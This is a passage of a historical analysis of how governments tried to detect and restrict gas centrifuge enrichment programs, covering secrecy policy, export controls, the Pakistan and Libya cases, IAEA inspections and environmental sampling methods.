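If outsiders could no longer count on detecting a plant, the obvious alternative was to keep other countries from learning how to build one. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) traces this policy to 1954, when Brazil tried to buy three laboratory centrifuges from a firm in occupied West Germany. The State Department objected and the occupation authorities refused permission. Brazil got the machines a few years later, once West Germany could make its own decisions.

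By 1960 the AEC regarded West Germany's unclassified program as the most advanced it knew of, so American secrecy would achieve little if the Germans kept publishing. But asking them to stop was awkward because West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons, and German officials feared that secret enrichment research would look like a weapons program. Companies might also demand compensation for investments they could no longer exploit. Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, disliked the idea and suggested an internationally controlled plant instead.

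In July 1960, an American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London to ask the three governments to keep their centrifuge work secret. The Germans were more willing than expected, provided that the British and Dutch also classified their work and that the talks remained confidential. All three governments accepted the American argument. The request reversed the roles of 1946, when, as Kleemans notes, the Netherlands had asked the United States for classified nuclear information.

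The Americans then sent their partners a guide to what they should classify. It covered the design and operation of plants and cascades, along with new machines, including any whose rotor walls moved at 400 meters per second or more. Earlier research stayed public, and British officials pointed out that it might already be enough to build an inefficient cascade that could make HEU. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch program, thought secrecy could still work because the Germans had not published the practical know-how.

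The confidential talks leaked within weeks to an American trade publication, which infuriated the Germans. In October the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on the centrifuge, so the effort to suppress the technology gave it wide publicity. West Germany announced that month that it would classify the work, and the Dutch followed in early 1961. The arrangement stayed informal because the Germans resisted American proposals to put it in writing.

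In August 1960, AEC chairman John McCone told the congressional committee on atomic energy that keeping the centrifuge secret might be almost impossible but was "worth trying". The United States tightly restricted access at home, and Burr reports that by late 1966 only 495 Americans had ever held a clearance for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for diffusion and more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons.

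Union Carbide's 1964 estimates give a rough idea of what this secrecy could achieve. Without knowledge of American work, a highly industrial country would take three years longer, and an intermediate country would take two years longer. Secrecy mattered most for countries with little industry, which could not succeed on their own. It could delay the others, but it gave inspectors no new way to find a plant.

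### Centrifuges and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1960 the AEC's staff proposed safeguards on exported centrifuges and controls on the uranium trade in addition to secrecy, because classification could protect only the latest advances. The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, included part of this approach. It allows exports of equipment specially designed for making fissile material only if the material the equipment processes is under safeguards. But it doesn't mention centrifuges or limit which countries may own an enrichment plant.

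Negotiators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty knew about centrifuges. The National Security Archive notes that the historian John Krige has written about the technology's place in the negotiating record. The treaty also had to accommodate allies that were already developing centrifuges to produce nuclear fuel. In March 1970, the month the treaty came into force, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the agreement that led to Urenco, their joint centrifuge company.

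The classified studies show that American officials had understood the danger of hidden centrifuge plants for a decade but had not found a way to detect them. Wood and colleagues write that the weakness of safeguards at centrifuge plants went largely unnoticed while only nuclear-armed states and their close allies had the technology, which may be true of public debate but not of these officials.

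### The Soviet conversion

Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had begun replacing diffusion with centrifuges at sites the CIA already knew about. The conversion is therefore a test of whether analysts could measure a known plant after its technology changed, but not of whether they could find a new one.

The Soviet government approved the pilot plant at Verkh Neyvinsk in October 1955. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, estimates that its roughly 2,400 machines could do about 1,500 SWU a year, or 0.6 SWU per machine. Making a significant quantity in a year would have taken more than 8,000 of these machines. The plant would have used a few tens of kilowatts at a site that drew about 1,000 megawatts.

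The results were good enough for the nuclear ministry's technical council to choose centrifuges over diffusion in 1958, according to *From Centrifuges to Batteries and 3D Printers*, in the newsletter of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. The first large plant, also at Verkh Neyvinsk, started up in stages, from 1962 to 1964 according to Bukharin and from 1964 to 1966 according to Podvig. Podvig estimates its capacity at 720,000 SWU a year, which raised the site's total by about 40%. A second site, Krasnoyarsk-45, started its first centrifuges in June 1964 in a building officially called the "chemical purification plant".

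Much of the change happened inside existing buildings. Workers stacked centrifuges in several layers to fit very large numbers into former diffusion halls. From 1967 they installed newer machines in two old buildings at Verkh Neyvinsk, each with about 60,000 square meters of floor space. One of these had held a diffusion plant with a capacity of about 100,000 SWU a year. With centrifuges, the two buildings together had a capacity of more than 2 million SWU a year. An analyst would have seen no change in the size of the roofs, and a drop in the power supply as diffusion equipment closed down.

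American knowledge lagged behind these events. In February 1960, Union Carbide's analysts wrote that there was no indication that anyone had run even two centrifuges connected together, although the Soviet pilot plant had been operating for more than two years. The CIA may have known more than it told a contractor, but the AEC's own officials weren't focused on Soviet centrifuges either. On August 22, 1960, the Soviet government ordered its first large centrifuge plant. Eight days later, McCone, who was concerned about centrifuges spreading to new countries, told Congress that "it isn't the Soviets we're worried about". Podvig's history does not date the West's discovery of the conversion, so it is unclear how long the lag lasted.

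Podvig's capacity figures can be used to check earlier American estimates. At Pierrelatte's efficiency, Reeves's estimate of 1,000 megawatts implies a capacity of about 1.3 million SWU a year at Verkh Neyvinsk in 1959. That falls between Podvig's estimates of 900,000 at the end of 1957 and about 1.8 million in 1962, so estimating capacity from electric power gave a reasonable result while the site relied on diffusion.

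The national totals were less accurate. Podvig's capacities for all four Soviet plants, assuming steady growth between the dates he gives, add up to about 13 million SWU by mid-1961 and 37 million by mid-1966. If all of it had gone into weapons material, the Soviet Union could have made about 67 tonnes of 90% enriched uranium by the first date and 190 by the second. The American estimate of about 1961 gave 76 tonnes for 1961 and projected 285 for 1966. The projection was therefore about 50% too high, even though it apparently did not allow for centrifuges. On the same assumptions, centrifuges had contributed only about 1 million SWU by 1966, so the main error up to that point was expecting diffusion capacity to grow too fast.

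Centrifuges could cause a much larger error in the other direction once they did most of the enrichment. By 1971, Verkh Neyvinsk had 4.88 million SWU a year of centrifuge capacity and 1.3 million of diffusion. At Pierrelatte's efficiency, the diffusion plant would have needed about 980 megawatts. The centrifuges, using a fiftieth as much power per SWU, would have needed only about 75. An analyst who measured the site's total power supply correctly but assumed that it still used only diffusion would have estimated its capacity at 1.4 million SWU a year, less than a quarter of the actual figure.

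## 1971–2004: controls on centrifuge parts

A centrifuge plant's power supply and floor area revealed little to analysts, so governments began to watch the goods needed to build one. A centrifuge needs metals, valves and electronics of unusually high quality, and in the 1970s most of the companies that made them were in Western Europe and North America. Their governments could require a license for a sale, refuse to grant one, and learn from the process who was trying to buy.

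### From the treaty to the trigger list

The NPT's export clause covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making fissile material but does not define the phrase. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states met in Vienna to agree on a definition, in a committee chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. Members of the Zangger Committee also wanted common terms of sale to keep commercial competition fair, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026). Without common terms, an exporter could have won contracts by requiring less inspection.

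The IAEA published the committee's list in September 1974. It became known as the trigger list because exporting a listed item triggers safeguards. A member may ship the item only if IAEA safeguards cover the nuclear material that the buyer will process with it. The committee's decisions have no standing in international law. Each member applies the list through its own export laws and sends the others a confidential yearly report on sales to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT. The list does not ban any exports, so a country that accepted inspection could buy a whole enrichment plant.

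India's nuclear test in May 1974 persuaded some suppliers that these terms were too weak, because India had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven of them, including France, which had not joined the NPT, began meeting in London in 1975 and became the core of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The group's guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978 as INFCIRC/254, ask members to show restraint in selling enrichment technology even to buyers that accept safeguards.

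The early lists covered enrichment equipment only in broad terms. The Zangger Committee added a few specific items in December 1978 and detailed centrifuge entries in February 1984, after Pakistan had already bought much of what it needed in Europe. Several later changes also followed the discovery of a program that had evaded the existing rules.

| Year | Change | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Zangger trigger list | Undefined export clause in the NPT |
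| 1978 | NSG guidelines | India's 1974 test |
| 1984 | Detailed centrifuge entries in the trigger list | A decade of centrifuge development |
| 1992 | NSG list of dual-use goods | Iraq's secret program |
| 1994 | Trigger-list entries for laser, electromagnetic and other methods | Routes other than diffusion and centrifuges |
| 2004 | NSG catch-all clause and UN Resolution 1540 | The Khan network |

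Dual-use goods, such as machine tools, strong alloys, vacuum equipment and power supplies, have ordinary industrial uses but could also help make a bomb. Iraq had bought many of them in the 1980s. In a 2014 chapter for Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense*, R. Scott Kemp writes that other governments missed Iraq's centrifuge program until Iraq disclosed it to IAEA inspectors after the 1991 war. The NSG met that year for the first time in more than a decade and agreed on a dual-use list in 1992. Members promised to refuse a sale if they saw an unacceptable risk that the buyer would use the goods for a nuclear explosive or in a plant outside safeguards.

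A catch-all clause requires a license for any item, listed or not, if the exporter knows or the authorities warn that it may be going to a weapons program. Several governments adopted such clauses in the 1990s, and the NSG added one to its guidelines in 2004. With such a clause, officials don't have to foresee every product a weapons program could use, but they can apply it only once they suspect the buyer.

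### Purchases as evidence

A license application lists the goods, the buyer and the stated use, so an official can check whether the three fit together. The official has reason to ask questions if the goods are far more precise than the stated use requires. When a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses a sale of dual-use goods, it informs the other members, which agree not to approve essentially the same sale without first consulting the government that refused it. If the buyer then tries another country, that attempt adds to the evidence. Analysts can also put together orders that look harmless individually and find that they match the parts list of a centrifuge plant.

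Many suspicious inquiries never lead to an export license application, so sales staff are an important source of information. Another is the export reports that states send the IAEA under the Additional Protocol, the 1997 agreement that widened the agency's access to information. The agency can compare these reports with what the importing state declares. Proposals to track AI chips through their sales rely on similar records. But an order for parts is better evidence of a program's existence than of its plant's location, since the delivery address may belong to a trading company.

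### Pakistan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm in 1972 that worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, the joint European centrifuge company. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. That autumn he spent about two weeks at Urenco's Dutch site in Almelo, where he helped translate German design documents. A colleague became suspicious, and in 1975 the firm moved Khan to less sensitive work. He left for Pakistan that December with stolen designs and information about Urenco's suppliers.

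Dutch officials had a chance to arrest Khan. Ruud Lubbers, the economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to leave Khan free so that it could follow his contacts. In 1983, a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the summons had not been properly served.

Because Khan knew the suppliers, Pakistan could go straight to companies that already made parts for Urenco or were able to. A Dutch firm sold it thousands of tubes of very strong steel despite the Dutch government's objections, arguing that the tubes needed no license. Swiss firms supplied vacuum equipment and a gas-handling system. When American diplomats complained, Swiss officials said the trigger list did not cover these goods. The list was then too general to settle such disputes, and the 1984 entries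 came too late to affect these sales.

An order placed in Britain exposed Pakistan's enrichment program. In 1978 Pakistani buyers, working through intermediaries, obtained power-control equipment that they said was for a textile mill but that resembled equipment in Britain's enrichment plant. Frank Allaun, a Labour member of Parliament, asked the government about the sale that July, and officials tightened the rules and stopped a follow-up order. The buyers then looked for components to build the equipment themselves and shipped some through Canada, where police seized a consignment in 1980.

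American officials now knew that Pakistan was building a centrifuge plant, and they spent much of 1979 asking allies to stop supplying it. In March the State Department proposed a presidential letter to Western leaders, and in April the United States cut off most aid to Pakistan. In November the diplomat Gerard Smith reported on talks in European capitals. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, and the United States came to need Pakistan as a base for supporting the Afghan resistance and resumed large-scale aid in 1981. Sokolski writes that the United States "sat on" its intelligence about Khan.

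Export controls did not stop Pakistan from getting nuclear weapons. It produced HEU in the early 1980s and tested weapons in 1998. But the controls did help reveal the program about two years after the main purchases began and several years before Pakistan had enough HEU for a weapon. They also caused some delay, since each blocked order forced Pakistan to find another supplier or make the part itself.

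The length of that delay is uncertain because the design Khan stole also caused delays. Kemp's chapter describes the machine as advanced and hard to build, and the drawings lacked important manufacturing specifications. Pakistani engineers made compromises that removed its advantage over simpler machines. Kemp thinks Pakistan would probably have progressed faster without the theft.

### Libya

Khan later turned the buying network into a selling one, and its customers included Iran and North Korea. Libya placed the largest order. In 1997 it received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for about 200 more, and around 2000 it ordered 10,000 machines of a better type. At 5 SWU a year each, the low end of Krass's range for the early 1980s, the 10,000 machines could have produced nine or ten significant quantities of HEU a year.

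The network avoided European controls by spreading the work across countries with weaker ones. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, which its owners said they thought were for the oil and gas industry. Dubai was the transit point. Malaysia was not in the NSG, and many of the parts were not recognizable as nuclear equipment without the full set of drawings. Carnegie Endowment (2013) later described the same weakness in nuclear trade generally, which once ran directly from seller to buyer but increasingly involves intermediaries in states that lack the means to control it.

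American and British intelligence services had penetrated the network by then. In October 2003 they learned that parts from the Malaysian factory were on the *BBC China*, a German-owned freighter sailing from Dubai to Libya. At their request, the owner diverted the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers. They missed another container of centrifuge parts, which reached Libya in March 2004. The Libyan government had renounced its program by then, and it reported the delivery itself.

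Libya had begun to change its policy before the seizure. Its officials approached Britain and the United States in March 2003, after years of sanctions, but first let American and British weapons experts into the country in October, after the ship's diversion. With its centrifuge parts in foreign hands, Libya could hardly deny having an enrichment program. On December 19 it announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. Kemp's chapter attributes the outcome to incentives, mainly relief from sanctions and better relations with the West.

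Dismantlement was quick because Libya cooperated. In January 2004 an American aircraft took the most sensitive documents and equipment to Oak Ridge, and a ship removed much of the rest in March. Inspectors found that Libya had tested small groups of centrifuges but had no working enrichment plant. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February and received a pardon the next day.

Export controls prevented Libya from buying a plant openly and helped delay its program by leaving it dependent on Khan, a black-market supplier. But Kemp, drawing on a 2005 American commission on intelligence, reports that the program went undetected for about 16 years. The same commission found that a "disproportionately large volume" of what American intelligence knew concerned Libya's purchases, and that it knew little or nothing about what Libya was doing with them. The spies who followed the shipments were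 watching Khan, so buying from him exposed a Libyan program that no one had found by looking at Libya.

In April 2004 the UN Security Council responded to the Khan network with Resolution 1540, which requires every member state to control exports of materials and technology for weapons of mass destruction. It also covers transit and brokering, which Dubai and the network's middlemen had provided. The resolution binds states that never joined the NSG, but each government decides how to write and enforce its own laws.

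### Kemp's case against supply controls

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued that these reforms addressed the wrong problem. In his view, nearly any state can now make a basic centrifuge without foreign help or goods that exporters can control. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the State Department, told MIT News in *3 Questions* that he had studied 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

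The US government released Zippe's reports on the Soviet centrifuge to the public, even though it was asking its allies for secrecy. Within about two decades, programs had begun in Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil, and Kemp believes that almost all of them used the reports.

Of the 20 countries that Kemp's chapter counts as having acquired centrifuges, 17 began with small, simple machines, and 14 developed theirs without foreign assistance to a level suitable for making weapons. (Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, puts that last number at 13 in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*.) The programs with known dates took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to develop a centrifuge ready for mass production. The early British team was as small and quick as Union Carbide's. Australia took almost six years, the longest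 on record, but never had more than six people on the project.

Kemp estimates that a weapons plant would need 5,000 simple centrifuges to produce 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. A workshop with 15 to 30 workers, few of them highly skilled, could build them within a year by making 20 a day. In 1959 a West German company offered a comparable machine for $235, or about $1,800 in 2012 prices, so 5,000 would cost about $9 million. Kemp's article, as quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), puts the cost of a complete plant at about $20 million.

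These figures rest on the assumption that each machine does about 1 SWU a year. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* gives 1 SWU or less for Urenco's early models, so the assumption is reasonable but a little generous. Weaker machines, like those in the Soviet pilot plant, would require a longer production run but would not change Kemp's argument.

A plant built from simple centrifuges largely escapes export controls, because the lists concentrate on specialized parts, materials and tools, and these machines need few of them. Catch-all clauses could cover ordinary goods, but only after someone had detected the program and persuaded other governments that its purpose was military. Diplomacy, sabotage and military attack also depend on detection. Kemp's examples of how badly detection can fail include the Soviet conversion to centrifuges, which by his account the United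 States learned of only after the Soviet Union collapsed. China started its centrifuge program in 1961, and American analysts remained unsure about it for almost two decades, even though an informant had told them in the 1970s that China was using centrifuges to make weapon-grade uranium.

He also expects stricter enforcement to make secret programs harder to detect. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran, Libya and South Africa all began work at home before they accepted outside help, and that help gave foreign intelligence services most of their chances to notice the programs. If governments eliminate the black market, the next state may continue without outside help and remain undetected.

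Kemp also considers multinational ownership of enrichment plants inadequate. A host government could seize such a plant and produce enough HEU for a weapon within days, and the project might train people for a secret plant elsewhere. He concludes that governments should focus on reducing states' desire for nuclear weapons, by reducing the threats they face and strengthening the stigma against the bomb. He points out that most countries able to make HEU have not built weapons.

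### Does delay matter?

Jenkins accepts most of this but stresses that Kemp is not proposing to abolish controls. Controls slow a state down by forcing it to develop its own technology and solve its own problems. According to Nextgov's *Expert*, Kemp also thinks they are useful against advanced centrifuges and against routes to the bomb that don't use centrifuges. Limiting a country to simple centrifuges helps because a plant with advanced ones needs far fewer machines and is easier to hide or rebuild.

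The value of delay depends on what governments do with the time. They had several years' warning about Pakistan, but the United States stopped pressing once it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Libya's slow progress left time for sanctions and negotiation to work before it had an enrichment plant.

Kemp's count is also weaker evidence about recent proliferators than it first appears. He lists eight countries that sought centrifuges for military purposes from the 1970s on: Pakistan, Brazil, Iraq, Libya, Iran, South Africa, Syria and North Korea. He reports that all eight received or were offered foreign help. Many of the unassisted successes came from industrial countries such as Sweden, Italy and Japan. "Unassisted" is a loose category, since the United States transferred centrifuge technology to Britain in 1960 and let Israeli students work with its experts.

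Kemp replies that several of the buyers had programs that were already succeeding or almost certainly would have succeeded alone. This is hard to test because they did buy. The trouble that the stolen design caused Pakistan gives his argument some support. Libya fits it less well, since it had money, about two decades and a supplier willing to sell it a whole plant, yet never got one working. Kemp attributes this to weak institutions and agrees that controls make such weaknesses worse. Controls are therefore much more effective against states that cannot organize a large engineering project than against states with competent engineers and a functioning bureaucracy.

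Both cases support the argument that purchases can reveal an enrichment program. Orders exposed Pakistan's program when its plant was still incomplete, and shipments led investigators to Libya's. But using controls to deny goods can conflict with using them to find programs, because a state that cannot buy abroad leaves no orders to find. An intelligence service may prefer to let a sale proceed and track the goods, as the CIA reportedly did with Khan in 1975. Khan spent the next 28 years building Pakistan's program and supplying others, which suggests how much harm that choice can do.

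### The Nuclear Suppliers Group today

The guidelines still have the two-part structure of 1992. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), in a presentation at that year's NPT review conference, divides them into rules for nuclear transfers and rules for dual-use goods, with catch-all controls and information exchange in the dual-use part. The Zangger Committee, which now has 39 members, also continues to revise its list. Its latest amendment, in November 2025, concerned heavy water for reactors and did not affect centrifuges.

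Much of the NSG's recent work is with companies and with governments outside the group. In April 2024 it held its fourth workshop with industry, on responsible supply and how to apply the controls. In 2025, its fiftieth year, it held a seminar for African states that already follow the guidelines or are considering them, according to a Nuclear Suppliers Group statement (2026). This outreach addresses the gap that the Khan network used in Malaysia and Dubai. Outsiders can't easily judge how much it achieves, because governments keep their notices of refused sales confidential.

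Governments have disagreed for years about who should belong to the group. In 2008 the group exempted India from the rule that buyers must have safeguards on all their nuclear activities, although India has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT. India applied for membership in 2016. China objected that members should belong to the treaty, and because the group works by consensus, one government can block an applicant. Admitting India would bring a capable supplier into the group's decisions but would also weaken the link between nuclear trade and the promise not to build weapons.

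## 1980–2008: inspections, environmental sampling and remote sensing

Export controls could show that a country was buying centrifuge parts, but not what a declared plant was making or where an undeclared one was. Inspectors dealt with declared plants first. The Netherlands had promised not to make nuclear weapons, so it had to accept inspections of its centrifuge plant at Almelo before anyone had agreed what the inspectors could see.

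### Getting inspectors into the centrifuge halls

The governments behind Urenco had kept centrifuge designs secret since 1960. Because the IAEA recruits its inspectors from many countries, these governments did not want inspectors in the halls where the machines ran. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from PNNL, a US government laboratory, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors asked to enter the Almelo plant and were turned away. From outside, he says, they could not give assurance that the plant was not enriching uranium to higher levels.

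Inspectors could still weigh and sample the cylinders of uranium hexafluoride that entered and left the plant. But if an operator brought in undeclared uranium, enriched it in the same machines and took it out through equipment inside the hall, the records for the declared cylinders would still balance. In 1980 the IAEA acknowledged that it had no experience of safeguarding enrichment plants.

That November, the United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia, all of which had centrifuge technology, set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. According to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), disputes over access had already delayed a standard safeguards approach for more than a decade, and Urenco's three governments struggled to agree among themselves. By late 1981 the British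 and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors. West Germany and Japan also disagreed with the United States about whether treaty safeguards should cover undeclared material. The negotiators left that question open and worked on technical measures.

After two and a half years, the participants settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access". *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1983) presents this as the best solution for commercial plants. Inspectors may ask to enter the cascade hall at random times, and the operator must let them in within two hours. Laughter explains that this gives the operator enough time to protect secret equipment, but not enough to remove all evidence of illicit work. The participants designed the visits mainly to detect HEU production, which they considered a greater danger than the theft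 of LEU.

Inside the hall, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can look for unexpected changes in the equipment and check the enrichment of the gas. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of a characteristic energy, which a detector can pick up through the wall of a pipe. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment* describes the project's choice of a "go/no-go" measurement. The instrument shows only whether the enrichment is within the permitted range, so inspectors do not learn the exact figure, which could reveal how well the machines perform.

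The British plant at Capenhurst later added instruments that measure the gas continuously and send a daily go/no-go message to Vienna. If a message indicates a problem, an inspector must visit to find the cause. Laughter reports that continuous monitors are less effective at the Hanzhong plant in China, which uses Russian centrifuges, because its pipes are steel, and that an operator could bypass them using the plant's flexible piping. Hanzhong is also too remote for surprise visits. Inspectors there rely more on routine visits, material accounting and estimates of the separative work the plant has done.

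### What Iraq hid beside its declared facilities

The Hexapartite approach applied only to declared plants. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, a UN Security Council resolution gave IAEA inspectors much wider rights there than any safeguards agreement did. They found a large weapons program that earlier inspections had missed. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) traces how the discovery changed the safeguards system.

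Iraq had declared two reactors and a fuel laboratory at its Tuwaitha research center. While inspectors visited these, Iraqi scientists used other buildings there to separate plutonium, make uranium hexafluoride and enrich uranium electromagnetically. (Electromagnetic separation sends charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more sharply.) Elsewhere, Iraq was running an electromagnetic plant at Tarmiya and building a second one at Ash Sharqat and a centrifuge plant at Al Furat.

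Under the standard agreement, the IAEA had routine access only to agreed points inside declared facilities. It could request a special inspection elsewhere, but governments regarded this as confrontational and thought it required compelling evidence. At least one government suspected Tarmiya before the war, though it thought the site had centrifuges. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have acted on such a tip. In the year before the war, governments also tracked and intercepted centrifuge parts bound for Iraq, but they did not share this evidence with the agency, possibly because the purchases did not reveal any particular site.

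The old rules also overlooked feed, which can reveal enrichment even when the machines improve. Iraq had produced more than 100 tons of uranium ore concentrate at Al Qaim without having to report the location or the amount. If the concentrate was 80% uranium, 100 tons would have been enough for about 13 significant quantities.

| What the old rules left out | How Iraq made use of it | Later change |
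|---|---|---|
| Other buildings at declared sites | Secret laboratories at Tuwaitha | Access to every building on the site |
| Uranium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment | Ore concentrate from Al Qaim | Information and access from mines to waste |
| Work that involves no nuclear material | Manufacture and testing of centrifuges | Reports on the manufacture of enrichment equipment |
| Trade in nuclear equipment | Imported centrifuge parts | Reports from exporting states |
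| New plants until 180 days before uranium arrives | Construction of Al Furat | Notice once a state decides to build |

The IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents member states, made the last of these changes in 1992 under existing agreements. To work out the rest, the agency began a review in 1993, called Program 93+2 because it was supposed to produce proposals within two years. The agency already had the legal authority for some measures, including the use of commercial satellite images, remote monitoring, and environmental sampling at places inspectors could already visit. Others needed each state's consent. Many governments worried about cost, and Germany feared that the IAEA would come to look like an "international police force".

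The model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997, requires states to report on a much wider range of activities, including their general ten-year plans for nuclear development (Congressional Research Service, 2017). But inspectors can visit a location outside the declared sites only to resolve a question or inconsistency, so something must first draw their attention to it. The reporting lists also leave out dual-use goods, which matter for the simple centrifuges that Kemp considers hardest to control.

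These measures apply only in states that have accepted the protocol. By March 2009 it was in force in 90 NPT parties. Six non-nuclear-weapon parties with more than one nuclear facility, including Iran, had not adopted it.

### How swipe sampling works

Iraq was also the first place where the IAEA used swipe sampling, which only national intelligence services had used before. Iraqi officials had removed much of the most incriminating equipment before inspectors arrived, but some dust remained. According to the IAEA, analysts found enriched uranium that matched no declared material, as well as extremely depleted uranium that could only have come from electromagnetic separation, a method that, as far as anyone knew, no country still used. These results and further inspections led Iraq to disclose its enrichment program.

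Handling uranium releases microscopic particles that settle on floors, tools and ventilation ducts and are very hard to remove completely. An inspector in clean gloves wipes a surface with a cotton cloth and seals the cloth in two bags to keep out dust from other sites. Inspectors usually take several samples from the same place so that laboratories can check a surprising result. The IAEA sends the samples out under code numbers, so the laboratories don't know which country they came from.

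A laboratory can dissolve a whole cloth and measure its average composition, but it may then miss a few unusual particles. If a cloth holds a thousand particles of uranium enriched to 4% and one particle of the same size enriched to 90%, the average is 4.09%, which looks like ordinary reactor fuel.

Particle analysis would find the 90% particle because it measures particles one at a time. Each is typically about a thousandth of a millimeter across and weighs a few trillionths of a gram. In one technique, technicians place the particles against a plastic film and expose them to neutrons in a reactor. Some of the uranium-235 splits, and the fragments leave tracks in the film that show which particles to pick out. A mass spectrometer then counts the atoms of each isotope. In another technique, a beam of ions knocks atoms off the particles and sends them directly into a mass spectrometer.

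Particles enriched above the level a plant has declared suggest secret production there or contamination from somewhere else. Depleted particles are a sign that someone has enriched uranium, since every enrichment plant produces tails. Uranium-236, the isotope missing from the Tomsk fur hat, indicates that some of the material has been in a reactor. Enrichment also concentrates uranium-234, which is lighter than uranium-235, and the ratio of the two isotopes can help analysts work out what feed an operator used.

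Inspectors can also use swipes to check a government's account of its past nuclear work. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium in a single campaign and obtained less than 100 grams. Samples of the plutonium and swipes from the sealed boxes where workers had handled it pointed to several campaigns.

It can be much harder to tell when or where the material was made. Britain's diffusion plant at Capenhurst closed in 1982, but Laughter reports that samples from the centrifuge plant next door still contain traces of the diffusion plant's HEU. Used equipment can also carry particles from one country to another, which investigators later had to consider as an explanation for samples taken in Iran. And a centrifuge plant that has not yet received uranium has no uranium dust to find.

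### Sampling a whole region

Wide-area sampling is meant to detect nuclear work when inspectors have no particular building in mind. They would collect air, water, soil, vegetation or dust at many points across a region. Wind or water would have to carry traces from the plant to one of those points, and the traces become more dilute along the way.

Experience with long-range monitoring was limited. *Wide-area monitoring to detect undeclared nuclear facilities* says the IAEA focused on short distances, except for a water sampling program in Iraq. When the IAEA's Board discussed the method in 1993, Britain questioned its value and accuracy, Germany doubted its reliability, and the United States wanted more field tests.

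The Additional Protocol reflects these doubts. Article 9 requires a state to give access for wide-area sampling or try to offer suitable alternative locations. But the IAEA may not request access until its Board has approved the method and the procedures for using it, and the agency has consulted the state. Sampling at a specific location does not need this approval. The approval requirement let governments accept wide-area sampling in principle without committing to a potentially expensive method that several considered unproven.

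STR-321, a 1999 study for the IAEA by specialists from several member states, assessed the method's feasibility and cost. Its conclusions led to a first field trial of air sampling, which looked for emissions from reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Reprocessing is a more promising target than centrifuge enrichment because cutting up and dissolving fuel releases radioactive gases. Researchers planned later trials at an enrichment plant.

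The cost of monitoring a large area depends heavily on how far away a sampling station can detect a plant. Wood and colleagues put the limit for a centrifuge plant at a few kilometers. If a station could detect every plant within 5 kilometers, it would cover about 79 square kilometers, and a country the size of Iraq would need more than 5,500 stations. At a range of 50 kilometers, it would need fewer than 60. A real network would need more stations in both cases, because their coverage would have to overlap and winds change. *Screening of Potential Sites for Undeclared Nuclear Facilities in Environmental Monitoring*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, refers to the "exorbitant costs" of monitoring large areas.

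Searching instead for the conversion plants that produce uranium hexafluoride, as R. Scott Kemp suggested in 2008, might increase the range of detection. When the gas escapes, it reacts with moisture in the air to form particles of uranyl fluoride (UO2F2), which the wind can carry. *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6 Released* (Kemp 2008) estimated the emissions of a small plant and modeled how they would spread, to find how far away samplers might detect them.

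The weakest part of the calculation is the source term, the amount of material released. Kemp had little emissions data and filled the gaps using the chemistry and thermodynamics of escaping gas, which gave only a coarse estimate. Making one significant quantity of HEU requires converting about 9 tonnes of hexafluoride. The plant would release 900 grams if it lost one part in ten thousand but only 9 grams if it lost one part in a million, and the detection range would differ greatly between the two. Kemp concluded that judging the method's feasibility would require more research.

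The method has other limits. Conversion does not change the proportion of uranium-235, so analysts would have to recognize the particles by their chemical form. They would also have to rule out emissions from declared plants. A confirmed detection would be valuable evidence of a secret program, but it would not lead inspectors directly to the centrifuges, which could be hundreds of kilometers away.

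### Listening for the motors

Centrifuge motors also produce a magnetic field that alternates at the frequency of their power supply. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, calculated how far away a sensor could detect the field of a plant with 1,000 P-2 centrifuges, a Pakistani model based on a Urenco design. Such a plant could make about 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year using 200 kilowatts of power and 500 square meters of floor space.

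Habib assumed that each rotor turned about 1,000 times a second and that its motor ran on current alternating at 4 kilohertz. Radio waves of that frequency are about 75 kilometers long, so a sensor within a few kilometers is measuring the local magnetic field around the motors. The maximum strength of that field is

B = μ₀m/2πR³

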